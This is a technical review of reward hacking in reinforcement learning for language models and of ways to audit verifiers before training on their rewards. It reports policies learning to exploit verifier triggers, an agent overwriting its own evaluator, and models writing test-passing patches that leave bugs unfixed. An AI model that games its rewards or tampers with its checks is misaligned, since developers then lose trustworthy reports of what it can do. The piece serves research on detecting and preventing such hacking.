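# Checking whether a reward signal is trustworthy before training on it

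## How a reward signal goes wrong

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers of large language models use this method heavily to improve reasoning in mathematics and programming, and have begun to extend it to medicine, science and open-ended writing. Its weak point is that the score is only a proxy for what the developer wants. For example, code can pass its tests and still be wrong. Earning high reward without doing what the designer intended is called reward hacking. Because the algorithm reinforces whatever scores well, a model that finds a hack is likely to repeat it.

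One defence is to audit the reward, which means checking whether an attempt deserved it before training the model on that attempt. The errors an audit needs to catch depend on how the ordinary training loop works and how its scores go wrong.

### The training loop

The model in training is called the policy: a rule that gives each possible output a probability. An episode is one attempt by the policy at one task, from prompt to final output. A verifier is any program or model that turns an episode into a reward. Many current systems train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) or a close variant. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, break one round of it into four steps:

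1. The policy produces a group of attempts at the same prompt, typically four or eight.
2. The verifier gives each attempt a reward, in the simplest case 1 for "accepted" and 0 for "rejected".
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the attempt's advantage.
4. The algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that attempts with a positive advantage become more likely and attempts with a negative one less likely.

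Suppose the policy makes eight attempts at a problem, two of them correct, and the verifier accepts only those two. The mean reward is 0.25, and each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one of the wrong attempts, the mean rises to 0.375 and all three accepted attempts get an advantage of about +1.29. The update then pushes the policy towards the mistake as hard as towards each correct attempt, and less hard towards the correct attempts than before.

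An audit fits most naturally between the second and third steps, when the scores exist but the algorithm has not yet compared them. Every advantage depends on the group mean, so removing one undeserved reward at that point also corrects the advantages of the other seven attempts. After the fourth step, the episode has already changed the policy, and an audit can only diagnose what went wrong.

If the verifier gives all eight attempts the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

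### Where the errors come from

The oldest and cheapest verifiers are rules and tests. A rule compares the final answer with a reference answer, and a test suite runs the policy's program on known inputs. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Where no such check exists, developers use either a reward model, trained on human or AI preferences to score outputs numerically, or a judge, which is a language model instructed to grade outputs.

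*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all of these signals lose some of the information about what people want, so very different behaviours can get the same score. A reward model tends to pick up surface features that correlated with human approval, such as an authoritative tone. A judge has the same blind spots as the model it runs on. A rule that checks only the final answer cannot distinguish a valid derivation from a lucky guess with invented working.

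*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, identifies four points where errors enter the loop. The reference answer may be wrong: in one sample of tasks that turn questions into database queries, 62% had annotation errors. Next, software has to extract the final answer from the policy's text and convert it to a standard form, and it may fail to match "1/2" with "0.5". *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of mathematics checkers, found that four common configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers mathematically identical to the reference. It also found a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

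The checker itself can also be faulty. Test suites miss bugs, and some judges will approve a response that consists of a single colon. For agents, which act on software on a user's behalf, a test may confirm that the requested change happened but not check what else the agent changed. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) identifies task templates with this fault and notes that it affects every run of the template.

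Finally, the policy may have access to the checker. An agent that can edit files can sometimes edit the tests. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi review, the small model Phi-4-mini could overwrite its evaluator and ended up hacking in 99.9% of attempts while solving 1.2% of the problems.

### Error rates and the strength of the signal

A verifier can be wrong in two directions. A false positive is a failed attempt that it accepts, and a false negative is a correct attempt that it rejects. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts that the verifier accepts. The false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct attempts that it rejects. Youden's index combines the two:

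J = 1 − FPR − FNR

A perfect verifier has J = 1, one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often has J = 0, and one that accepts wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative J. Real verifiers vary widely. On MATH-500, a standard set of 500 math problems, Gupta and Joshi report that a rule-based checker had 10.4% false negatives and no false positives, for a J of about 0.9. A language-model verifier on the same problems had 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives, for a J of about 0.5.

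The index J matters because step three of the loop subtracts the group mean, which removes any reward that correct and failed attempts have in common and leaves only the difference between them to learn from. If the chance of an error depends only on whether the attempt was correct, correct attempts earn 1 − FNR on average, failed attempts earn FPR, and the difference is J. With a perfect verifier, the difference is 1. With 20% false positives and 10% false negatives, it is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so the signal is 70% as strong. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales the result again but cannot change its sign.

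Rad and colleagues turn this into an equation of motion. Let p be the probability that the policy gives a wrong answer to a prompt, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In the simplest version of their model, with one type of right answer and one type of wrong answer,

rate of change of p = −η · (J/σ) · p²(1 − p)²

The last factor vanishes when p is 0 or 1, because a group whose attempts are all right or all wrong gives no contrast between right and wrong answers. Otherwise, the outcome depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers die out. If it is zero, the policy drifts, and if it is negative, wrong answers take over. Noise that leaves J above zero changes how fast the policy learns but not where it ends up, which is what the paper's title refers to.

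The experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on Python programming problems, with the verdicts of a trusted test suite flipped at chosen rates. The model solved about 12.8% of held-out problems before training. After two passes through about 10,000 training problems, it solved 20.8% with clean rewards, 18.6% at J = 0.7, 13.4% at J = 0 and 0.16% at J = −0.1.

The sign of J therefore has the effect the theory predicts. The runs cannot show that they would all have reached the same accuracy, because they stopped after 1,410 updates, when the noisy ones were still well behind. The theory also makes an exception for training with a KL penalty, which is common in practice and discourages the policy from drifting away from the original model. With that penalty, the policy settles at a compromise that depends on J, and noise lowers final accuracy however long training lasts. J may also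 miss a difference between types of error. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0% when all the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when all were false positives.

### How much random error a policy can tolerate

Training can often tolerate a great deal of error in the reward. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics and inverted the rewards for a random share of questions, so that every wrong attempt at those questions earned 1 and every right attempt earned 0. With 40% of questions inverted, the model climbed from about 5% to a peak of 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% with clean rewards. Inverting the rewards for half the questions, which makes J zero, stopped it from learning.

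Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found something similar in programming. Their Qwen3 8B policy stayed within about one percentage point of the clean result when they inverted up to 20% of groups, and within about two points at 30%. These estimates are uncertain, and at 20% the data are compatible with a loss of 2.9 points. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it, so inverting groups with probability p multiplies the clean average advantage by 1 − 2p, which is again J.

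The two research teams disagree about the effect of errors that hit single attempts rather than a whole group of attempts. Lv and colleagues say such errors only slow convergence. Plesner and colleagues tested them at a rate of 10% and got a best score of 0.864, against 0.891 for whole-group errors at the same rate and 0.900 for clean rewards. The 0.864 comes from only two runs, so the result is suggestive at best, but it is plausible because scattered errors scramble the order of the attempts in a group, while whole-group inversion either keeps or reverses it.

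Tolerance also depends heavily on the model. When Lv and colleagues repeated their experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero at 30% inversions, although J there is 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning at worst. They attribute the failure to the model's weak reasoning. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) reaches the compatible conclusion that noisy or meaningless rewards help only where the model is already well suited to the task, and finds that they do not help Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics.

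Part of the improvement in the Qwen results may have come from the model having already seen the test problems. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a close relative of the model that Lv and colleagues used, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards. Gupta and Joshi report that, given the first 60% of each problem's text, it can reproduce the rest for more than half of that benchmark. A model that has seen the test may improve under almost any reward. Researchers still dispute how much of the gain this explains, but it is a reason to be careful about treating "tolerates 40% errors" as a fact about reinforcement learning in general.

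### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

Everything so far assumes that the policy can't influence when the verifier errs. This assumption often fails in practice. A verifier that mishandles a certain format will mishandle it every time, and a policy that explores widely enough will find that format.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero et al., 2026) distinguishes random errors in the reward from systematic ones. The chance of a random error may depend on whether the output is correct, but not on anything else about the question or the output. The chance of a systematic error depends on some other feature of them, such as a keyword. The rate of systematic errors can therefore change during training, as the policy learns to produce or avoid that feature, while the rate of random errors stays fixed.

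Their experiments use long sums of decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers chose this task because the correct answer is always known, so they could plant a precise fault in the verifier and still measure the policy's true accuracy throughout. They trained two open models for 500 steps under each fault and tested them on 500 fresh problems. The table gives the percentage solved on a single attempt.

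| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects a random 50% of right answers | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
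| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Training the Qwen model with a verifier that randomly accepts half of all wrong answers lowers its score by about three points, but its performance collapses when the verifier is wrong only on outputs that contain a particular word.

The group comparison explains the collapse. At the start of training, an honest attempt at the sum is right about one time in five, while an output containing the word "python" earns the reward every time. Such outputs therefore beat the group mean whether or not the sum is right, and the policy produces more of them. The policy also learned the behaviour that goes with the word, rather than just adding the word to otherwise sound working. It wrote Python-like code, which nothing executed, and followed it with an invented result. "Certainly" did less damage because that word tends to open a normal worked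 solution. With "certainly", accuracy rose for a while and then stalled, because almost every attempt was earning full reward and the rewards within a group no longer differed.

To predict which triggers do harm, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage as the average advantage, computed with a perfect verifier, of the outputs that contain the trigger. A negative value means that these outputs are worse than average at the real task. They then trained OLMo3-7B about sixty times, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Among phrases with a negative conditional advantage, frequent ones led to collapse, while rare ones mostly faded as the policy improved. For example, "reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but the first appeared in 12.8% of initial outputs and the second in 5.9%. The policy trained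 with "reason step by" began repeating its instructions and ended at an accuracy of 0.02, while the one trained with "let me verify" reached 0.89.

A verifier's error rate before training is a poor guide to how well training will go. The clearest evidence comes from a verifier that accepts near misses. Restricting it to near misses on only one side of the true answer, which halved its tolerance range, removed errors and added none. Yet results got worse, markedly so for OLMo, probably because a one-sided tolerance steadily pushes the policy towards overestimates or underestimates.

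Whether a fault does harm also depends on the policy being trained. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it was unaffected by the fault that ruined the base model. Gupta and Joshi therefore call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. By that standard, some real faults are harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports that leaky tests for short Python programs inflated the training reward but did not change held-out accuracy.

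False negatives affect training quite differently, even when they are systematic. In an extreme test, Egashira and colleagues rejected every answer written in English, and the Qwen model switched to Chinese and kept improving. Training pushes a policy away from answers that are wrongly rejected and towards answers that are wrongly accepted. But if a checker rejects everything in some domain, the policy cannot get around the false negatives and has nothing in that domain to learn from. A long enough delay in learning is also a loss when the training budget is fixed, as OLMo's 80.0 in the table shows.

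Arithmetic with planted keywords is very different from a commercial training run. The pattern held across three random seeds, three training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter model, but always on the same task. Evidence from less artificial verifiers is consistent with it. Gupta and Joshi describe a run against a language-model judge that scored stock openings too highly. By the end, 94% of the policy's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:". *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports training a 4-billion-parameter policy against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact one scored every attempt in the background. Training against a verifier that accepted too many wrong answers lowered the true reward in every replication. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) holds the false-positive rate fixed and varies only how many prompts share the same wrong but accepted answer. It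 finds that sharing can either suppress hacking or amplify it. The evidence is still narrow, because 44 of the 46 studies in the survey that train a policy use a Qwen model, and most of the tasks are mathematical.

### What an audit should look for first

Egashira and colleagues also made the "python" trigger unreliable, with results that bear directly on audits. When the trigger earned a reward 80% of the time, training was slow and troubled but no longer ended in collapse. When it earned a reward half the time, the policy did not exploit it at all, and the training curve was close to the clean one. This may be because the policy, once it gets better at arithmetic, earns a reward more than half the time by answering honestly, so honest answers score better on average than the trigger within a group.

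An auditor that withdraws the reward from half of all hacks would have much the same effect as that unreliable trigger. This suggests that an imperfect audit can still be useful, but only if its misses are random. If the auditor reliably misses one form of hack, the policy still has a trigger that is rewarded every time and can learn to produce it. Using a perfect verifier on one training step in ten largely restored the runs that had stalled, while "python" runs needed it on every second step to avoid collapse. In most cases, though, the policy kept producing the trigger, now alongside correct working.

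These results suggest that an audit should look first for exploitable false positives, because training can raise their rate from near zero to near 100%. Random errors slow training, but developers can partly correct for them if they know the rates. Most false negatives also just slow training, so an auditor that is somewhat too strict makes the less harmful kind of mistake. A single estimate of the verifier's accuracy, made on a fixed set of answers before training, is badly suited to finding exploitable false positives. The auditor has to look at what the current policy is producing, especially features that are becoming more common among the episodes that earn full reward.

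## What the reward data alone cannot reveal

A feature that spreads among fully rewarded episodes may be a hack or a sound method that the policy has just learned, and the verifier accepts the outputs either way. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that no method using only the training data can be guaranteed to distinguish the two cases, however complete the data are. An audit therefore needs information about correctness that does not come from the verifier under audit.

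### Three answers and one training record

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, *a*, *b* and *c*, to which the policy initially assigns probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The verifier accepts *a* and *b* and rejects *c*. One of the accepted answers is correct and the other is a hack, but the verifier's output doesn't show which is which.

Suppose we train the policy twice from the same start and with the same random choices, once on a task where *a* is the hack and once on a task where *b* is. Both runs sample the same first answer and receive the same reward, because the verifier accepts *a* and *b* on either task. The update uses only the samples and their rewards, so both runs enter the second step with the same policy. The same reasoning applies to every later step.

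Moya and colleagues define the training record of such a run broadly. It includes every prompt, output and reward, the policy's parameters, probabilities and gradients, and anything a program can compute from them. The two runs above have identical records if they make the same random choices. Different choices produce different records, but each possible record is as likely in one run as in the other.

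A developer who sees in the record that *a* is becoming more common might lower its probability. This suppresses a hack if *a* is the hack, but it suppresses a correct answer if *b* is the hack. Any rule that uses only the record has the same problem, because the record is identical in both cases and the rule therefore makes the same change.

The general result assumes a verifier that accepts every correct answer, so a rejected answer must be wrong, but an accepted one may be right or wrong. There are 2ⁿ ways to label *n* accepted answers as right or wrong, and all of them produce the same record. If the verifier can also reject correct answers, even more labellings are possible.

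### Detection, identification and control

Proposition 4.1 concerns detection, which here means raising an alarm when hacks exist. The record has the same distribution on a task where every accepted answer is correct as on one where the same verifier accepts some hacks. An alarm based on this record that goes off in 80% of the runs with hacks therefore also goes off in 80% of the runs without them, however long training lasts.

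Even if the developer already knows that the policy produces both correct answers and hacks, Proposition 4.2 still rules out a guarantee that a monitor can tell which are which. Reversing every label in a labelling of the accepted answers gives another labelling that also contains both kinds of answer and leads to the same record. Each prediction a monitor makes about an accepted answer is right under one labelling and wrong under the other, so its error rates under the two labellings add up to 100%. Its error rate is therefore at least 50% under at least one of them.

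A developer might pursue the weaker goal of reducing hacks without identifying each one. Moya and colleagues define selective control as lowering the total probability of hacks without lowering that of correct answers. In the three-answer example, this means lowering the probability of *a* but not *b* if *a* is the hack, and of *b* but not *a* if *b* is the hack. No update can do both, and one that achieves selective control under either labelling does harm under the other, because it lowers the probability of the correct answer. Proposition 4.3 extends this result to any correction that uses only the record.

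That proposition covers several standard defences. A KL penalty limits how much the probability of hacks can change, but it does not determine whether that probability rises or falls. Pulling a policy towards its starting point can even bring hacks back. In an example from Moya and colleagues, the policy has come to favour the correct answer more strongly than the original model did, and a penalty that restores the original odds undoes the improvement.

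They also tested a penalty on large reward gradients, which other researchers have proposed as a remedy for reward hacking. The test used a contextual bandit, a simple problem in which the policy chooses one response to each prompt and immediately gets a reward. Each of the eight prompts had 16 correct responses, 16 hacks and 16 rejected responses, and the researchers scored each run under both the original labels and the reversed ones. Without the penalty, no update achieved selective control under the original labels, and every update did under the reversed ones. With the strongest penalty, fewer than a quarter of the updates achieved it under the original labels, and none did under the reversed ones. No update at any penalty setting achieved it under both.

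Gupta and Joshi point to versions of GRPO that use the verifier's error rates to correct the training signal for random noise. Those rates also can't be determined from the reward data alone, which show only what share of attempts the verifier accepts. An acceptance rate of 50% fits a perfect verifier and a policy that is right half the time, but it fits equally well a verifier with 20% false positives and no false negatives, and a policy that is right 37.5% of the time.

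### How hacks grow from within training

Training generally changes the balance between correct answers and hacks, even though the reward treats them alike. Moya and colleagues show why in an idealised model of training, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps.

Let *p* now stand for the probability that the verifier accepts an output, and *q* for the share of accepted outputs that are hacks. Let G, H and N be the gradients of the log-probability of correct answers, hacks and rejected answers. Each gradient is the direction in which a small change to the policy's parameters raises the probability of that group fastest. Then

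rate of change of log(hacks / correct answers) = p(1 − p) · [ (H − G)·(G − N) + q·|H − G|² ]

The hacked share grows exactly when the bracket is positive (Proposition 3.2). The bracket's second term, hack bias, is never negative. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of accepted outputs, so training pushes towards hacks more strongly as that share grows.

The first term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, if correct solutions tend to be better formatted than rejected ones, and hacks better formatted still, a step towards good formatting helps the hacks most. Leakage is negative when learning to be correct moves the policy away from the hacks, and if it is negative enough, it outweighs hack bias.

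In the three-answer example, with a separate parameter for each answer, leakage is −1 and hack bias is 2*q*, so the hacked share grows if hacks make up more than half of the accepted outputs. Because *a* starts at 0.3 and *b* at 0.2, training makes *a* more common relative to *b*. In the same training run, the hacked share rises from 60% if *a* is the hack and falls from 40% if *b* is the hack.

A growing hacked share does not always mean fewer correct answers, because the verifier is also accepting more outputs overall. By Proposition 3.1, correctness falls when the loss from the changing mix exceeds the gain from rising acceptance:

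p · (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) · (rate of change of p)

For example, if the policy starts with probabilities of 0.75 for *a*, 0.05 for *b* and 0.2 for *c*, the reward rises while *b* becomes rarer. If *b* is the correct answer, the policy gets worse even though its reward is rising.

In the bandit experiments, the change in correctness during training depended on the starting mix of outputs. The verifier initially accepted two thirds of outputs in every run. When 10% of the accepted outputs were hacks, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. A small neural network gave the same pattern. The rejected answers also mattered. With the hacked share fixed at 30% and hack bias starting at 1.2, the researchers varied the initial leakage by changing only the features of the rejected answers. When leakage started at +1, correctness rose briefly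 and then fell. At −1 it began to fall later, and at −3 it kept rising. The verifier's reward went up in every case.

These results are a reason to audit early, while hacks are rare and hack bias is weak. They also fit Egashira and colleagues' finding that frequent triggers tended to take over while rare ones faded. But the formula describes the direction of change at one moment, and the gradients change during training. Real training also takes finite steps from noisy samples, so the formula is better for understanding how hacks grow than for forecasting a particular run.

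### The corrupted reward channel

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem for an agent that moves between states, each with a true reward and an observed reward. A corruption function, which can differ between states, maps the true reward to the observed one. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. The robot cannot tell whether showering is really that valuable or the sensor is broken.

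Their Theorem 11 measures failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than one that knows the true reward function. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest possible. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image in which good states are bad and the corruption hides the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both, so it behaves the same way, and whatever it gains in one it loses in the other.

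Moya and colleagues derive their limits with much less freedom to invent hostile cases, because their rewards are only 0 or 1 and the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Their result applies to both the learner and the developer who monitors the training.

Everitt and colleagues then ask which assumptions would make the problem solvable. They suppose that the designers can guarantee that some states are free of corruption, and that at most *k* of the others are corrupt. These assumptions are still not enough for an ordinary agent, even if it treats the observed reward as evidence about the true reward. In their worst case, where two of the 100 states at risk are corrupt, such an agent loses an average of 0.99 out of a possible 1 per step. It can observe a state's reward only from within that state, so it never gets evidence that contradicts a corrupt reading.

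The agent can recover the true reward if it can learn about each state from elsewhere, either from a guaranteed safe state or from more than 2*k* different states. In the second case, a majority vote works because at most *k* of the reports are wrong. An audit applies the same idea by judging an episode through a channel that the episode has not corrupted.

Their other remedy, quantilisation, adds no information but makes the agent optimise less hard. The agent picks at random among states whose observed reward is above a threshold. On a small grid with four genuine goals and one corrupt tile, a standard learning algorithm had an average observed reward of 0.924 and a true reward of 0.009. Quantilising agents received a true reward of 0.67 to 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one genuine goal, they received 0.05 to 0.38. The method relies on an assumption about the verifier, that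 corrupt states are rare among those with high observed rewards.

The theory also assumes that the corruption function is fixed and that the agent cannot influence it. A coding agent that can edit its own tests violates that assumption.

Outside information is not always enough. *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (2026) gives language models a verified record to help them diagnose a corrupted reward channel. The models identified corrupted channels more easily than they confirmed sound ones. Models also stated the correct reasoning but still pursued the observed reward.

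### What the theorems leave open

The propositions rule out a guarantee that holds for every possible labelling of the accepted answers, but they do not imply that every monitor fails on every task. Most labellings are absurd to anyone who understands the task. For example, an auditor that can multiply can reject a labelling that treats 7 × 8 = 54 as correct.

The record contains the full text of each output, but not the knowledge needed to judge whether it is correct. An auditor that reads the output using its own knowledge of the task adds evidence from outside the record, so the result about reward data alone does not apply. This is true even if the auditor is a language model with no access to hidden tests or human labels, because its knowledge comes from its own training, which is separate from the verifier's verdicts.

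More detailed measurements of the policy do not show on their own which outputs are reward hacks. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) computes a compact summary of the gradient for each output and groups similar ones. The groups may separate hacks from honest work very well, but the method requires inspecting sample outputs from each group to tell which is which. That judgement comes from outside the record, even when the record includes gradients.

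A check can also fail where the theorem doesn't apply. *BenchShield* (2026) gave a language model the task description, an agent's actions and the official outcome, and asked whether the agent had hacked the reward. The model was right 36.4% of the time. By majority vote over three trials, it missed 65% of the hacks and flagged 62.5% of the honest runs, so withholding reward from flagged runs would have penalised honest runs more often than hacks. The sample covered only 26 tasks. The model probably did badly because it had no record of how the reward was produced. The researchers also used the grader's source code and the task's configuration to label the runs, which helped them establish whether a suspicious action could have affected the score and whether it did.

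### Where outside evidence comes from

Audits differ in the evidence they use, and so in the hacks they are likely to miss.

| Outside evidence | Audits that use it | What must hold | Hacks it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariance: some changes should not affect correctness | Equivalent answers, paired rewrites, renamed tasks | The change really leaves correctness alone | Those that survive the change |
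| Other verifiers | Stricter checkers, ensembles, debate | The verifiers make different mistakes | Those that fool all of them |
| Human labels | Judge calibration, spot checks | The labels are right and apply to similar episodes | Unfamiliar kinds, and those that fool people |
| A trusted earlier distribution | Anomaly detection, penalties for drift | The earlier behaviour was mostly honest | Those already common in it |

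Checking whether a verifier gives equivalent answers the same verdict can provide firm evidence of errors, even when no one knows the right answer. *Where the Verifier Fails* rewrites reference answers using changes guaranteed to preserve their mathematical meaning, so every rejection is a proven false negative. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on 49.9% of pairs.

To catch false positives, an auditor needs to change the task in a way that makes hacks fail but lets real solutions pass. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) applies this to tasks where a model must infer a general rule from labelled examples. Some models listed each example's label instead of inferring the rule, and this passed a verifier that checked only those labels. When the verifier also required the answer to work on a logically identical version of the task, real rules still passed but lists of labels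 failed. In controlled training runs, the original check led models to use the shortcut, and the stricter check eliminated it.

*VoirDire* (Shin and Sala, 2026) proves a parallel limit for groups of judges, and invariance helps there too. Shin and Sala change an answer's length or formatting while trying to preserve its quality, and treat any shift in the scores as bias. If the change accidentally improves the answer, the method counts a sound judgement as bias.

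A second verifier helps only where its mistakes differ from those of the first. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) generates adversarial outputs and looks for cases that a faulty verifier accepts and a stricter one rejects. This method misses outputs that both verifiers wrongly accept. Language-model judges share many errors, so *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) uses a small set of trusted labels to measure the overlap. Agreement among the policy's own attempts is even weaker evidence. Gupta and Joshi list the policy's majority vote among the rewards that some researchers now use in place of an answer key. A program can compute that vote from the record, so it is evidence of correctness only if we assume the policy is usually right.

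Human labels address the problem most directly, because each one rules out every labelling that contradicts it. Moya and colleagues use such labels to correct the training update itself. Strictly, though, a label on one output gives no information about any other. To use labels on a few hundred episodes to judge millions, the auditor must also assume that similar outputs deserve similar labels. That assumption is weakest for a new kind of hack that resembles honest work.

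A trusted earlier distribution is behaviour, usually the original model's, on which developers have reason to believe the reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on a formal version of this idea, in which the verifier's reward correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a reference policy. The two rewards may diverge without limit on behaviour that the reference policy never shows. An unfamiliar output that earns full reward therefore deserves scrutiny, but the correlation cannot be used to tell whether it is a hack. Training is supposed to produce behaviour that the original model did not show, so a real improvement can look just as unusual.

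## Testing the verifier before the first episode

Developers can collect much of the outside evidence about a verifier before training starts. They give it outputs whose correctness they can establish independently, then count its mistakes. This takes few resources compared with a training run, and it lets developers fix faults before the policy can exploit them.

### Fuzzing a verifier

Fuzzing is a method from software testing in which one program generates large numbers of awkward inputs to find those that another program mishandles. Ray adapts it to verifiers in five steps:

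1. The developer writes a few tasks, each with a correct answer and the rules that an output must follow.
2. The fuzzer turns these into many outputs through known kinds of change. Some changes keep the answer correct, such as writing a fraction in another form, while others make it wrong, such as adding a contradictory answer. The label "correct" or "incorrect" follows from the change.
3. The verifier under test and a stricter one both grade every output.
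4. The fuzzer logs the two verdicts next to the label.
5. The developer computes error rates from the log and inspects the outputs that the first verifier accepted and the stricter one rejected.

Each of these disputed outputs may point to a missing check. The developer adds the check and reruns the test on new variations, in case the new check blocks only the exact wording that exposed the fault.

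Ray tried this on deliberately faulty verifiers for arithmetic, short programs and tool calls, which are structured requests from an agent to other software. The faulty verifiers accepted 83% of wrong outputs in arithmetic, 56% in programming and 87% in tool calls, while stricter versions accepted none. These rates are weak evidence about real verifiers, because Ray planted the faults and designed the outputs to trigger them. The effects of individual repairs are more informative. In arithmetic, requiring a clearly marked final answer cut the false-positive rate from 83% to 23%. Adding a check for contradictions didn't change the rate, and a tighter numerical comparison then reduced it to zero.

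Ray also let a simple learning algorithm choose among a fixed pool of output templates. With the faulty arithmetic verifier as its reward, the algorithm earned an average of 0.97, while only 17% of its outputs satisfied the stricter verifier. Ray did not train a language model in this experiment, so it shows only that reward feedback quickly leads a learning algorithm to such faults when some of the available outputs exploit them.

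The results were milder on existing software. The open-source checker math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong outputs. All ten contained the right value but did not state it as the final answer, so whether accepting them was an error depends on the format the developer requires. A checker built on the algebra library SymPy accepted none of the 60, but it could interpret only 76% of all the outputs, against 90% for math-verify. A third program rejected all 80 faulty tool calls, but only because it could not read any of them. A low false-positive rate therefore means little unless we also know what share of the outputs the verifier could interpret.

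### Error rates of math checkers and code tests

Rule-based math checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three of them on answers from a strong reasoning model. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they rejected 14% of correct answers on average and 22% on a harder set of problems. Wrong rejections were more common for stronger models, which solve problems whose answers are harder to put into a standard form.

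*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used checker had marked wrong. Two language models judged 38.5% of them correct, and a manual review of 200 of those found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejected answers, so it is not comparable with the 14%, which is a share of correct ones. The most common causes of these wrongful rejections were differences in language, formatting and notation. Many such errors are easy to repair. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, spaces and punctuation, such as a full stop after the answer, caused 93% of one checker's failures. The checker that accepted off-by-one answers from 10,000 upwards did so because it allowed an error of one part in 10,000, however large the number.

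These rejections deprive the policy of useful examples. Early in one of the training runs that Xu and colleagues examined, the checker found no correct attempt for 50% of prompts, while the language models found none for only 35%. So for 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once but received no reward. One remedy is to have a language model recheck only the rejected answers. Huang and colleagues gained 2.3 points of accuracy this way, but training took 25.7% longer, and the policy could learn to exploit the language model's judgments.

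Test suites for code mostly err in the other direction, by accepting wrong solutions. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of reported faults in real software. A language model tried to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the fault. Rajan then ran each passing patch and the reference fix on the same inputs, and counted a task as hackable if their behaviour differed. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 22.4% of tasks were hackable. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the average over three runs was 57.8%.

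A hackability rate therefore depends on the attacker and what it knows, as well as on the tests. Rajan had shown the attacker part of the reference fix as a warning of what not to submit. Without that excerpt, the newer model's rate fell to 32.0%. Some of the patches that differ from the reference fix may also be valid alternatives. In the runs with the excerpt, the difference appeared on an input described in the fault report for only 21.8% of tasks.

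An attacker's patch can pass the tests without being an exploit. An earlier version of Rajan's audit flagged 14 tasks using the older attacker, but on three of them every passing patch was the correct fix.

A task can be hackable without policies usually hacking it. Rajan applied the same comparison to patches that the creators of a public training set had kept because they passed the tests. Among 873 patches whose text differed from the reference, 19.4% behaved differently from it on a case in the fault report, and a language model judged 6.9% to be wrong fixes. No person checked those judgements, and a second model's review would put the 6.9% figure at 10.1%.

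### Measuring leaks task by task

An average error rate does not show which tasks need repair. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* measures false positives separately for each task and tracks them during training. The study uses MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with about three tests each, and an extended version with about 105 additional tests per problem. It preregistered its main hypotheses and analyses, fixing them in writing before the data existed.

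The audit samples 16 programs per task from the untrained model. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that then fail the additional ones. The experiment then trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using either the original tests or the additional ones as the reward. Each version is run with five random seeds.

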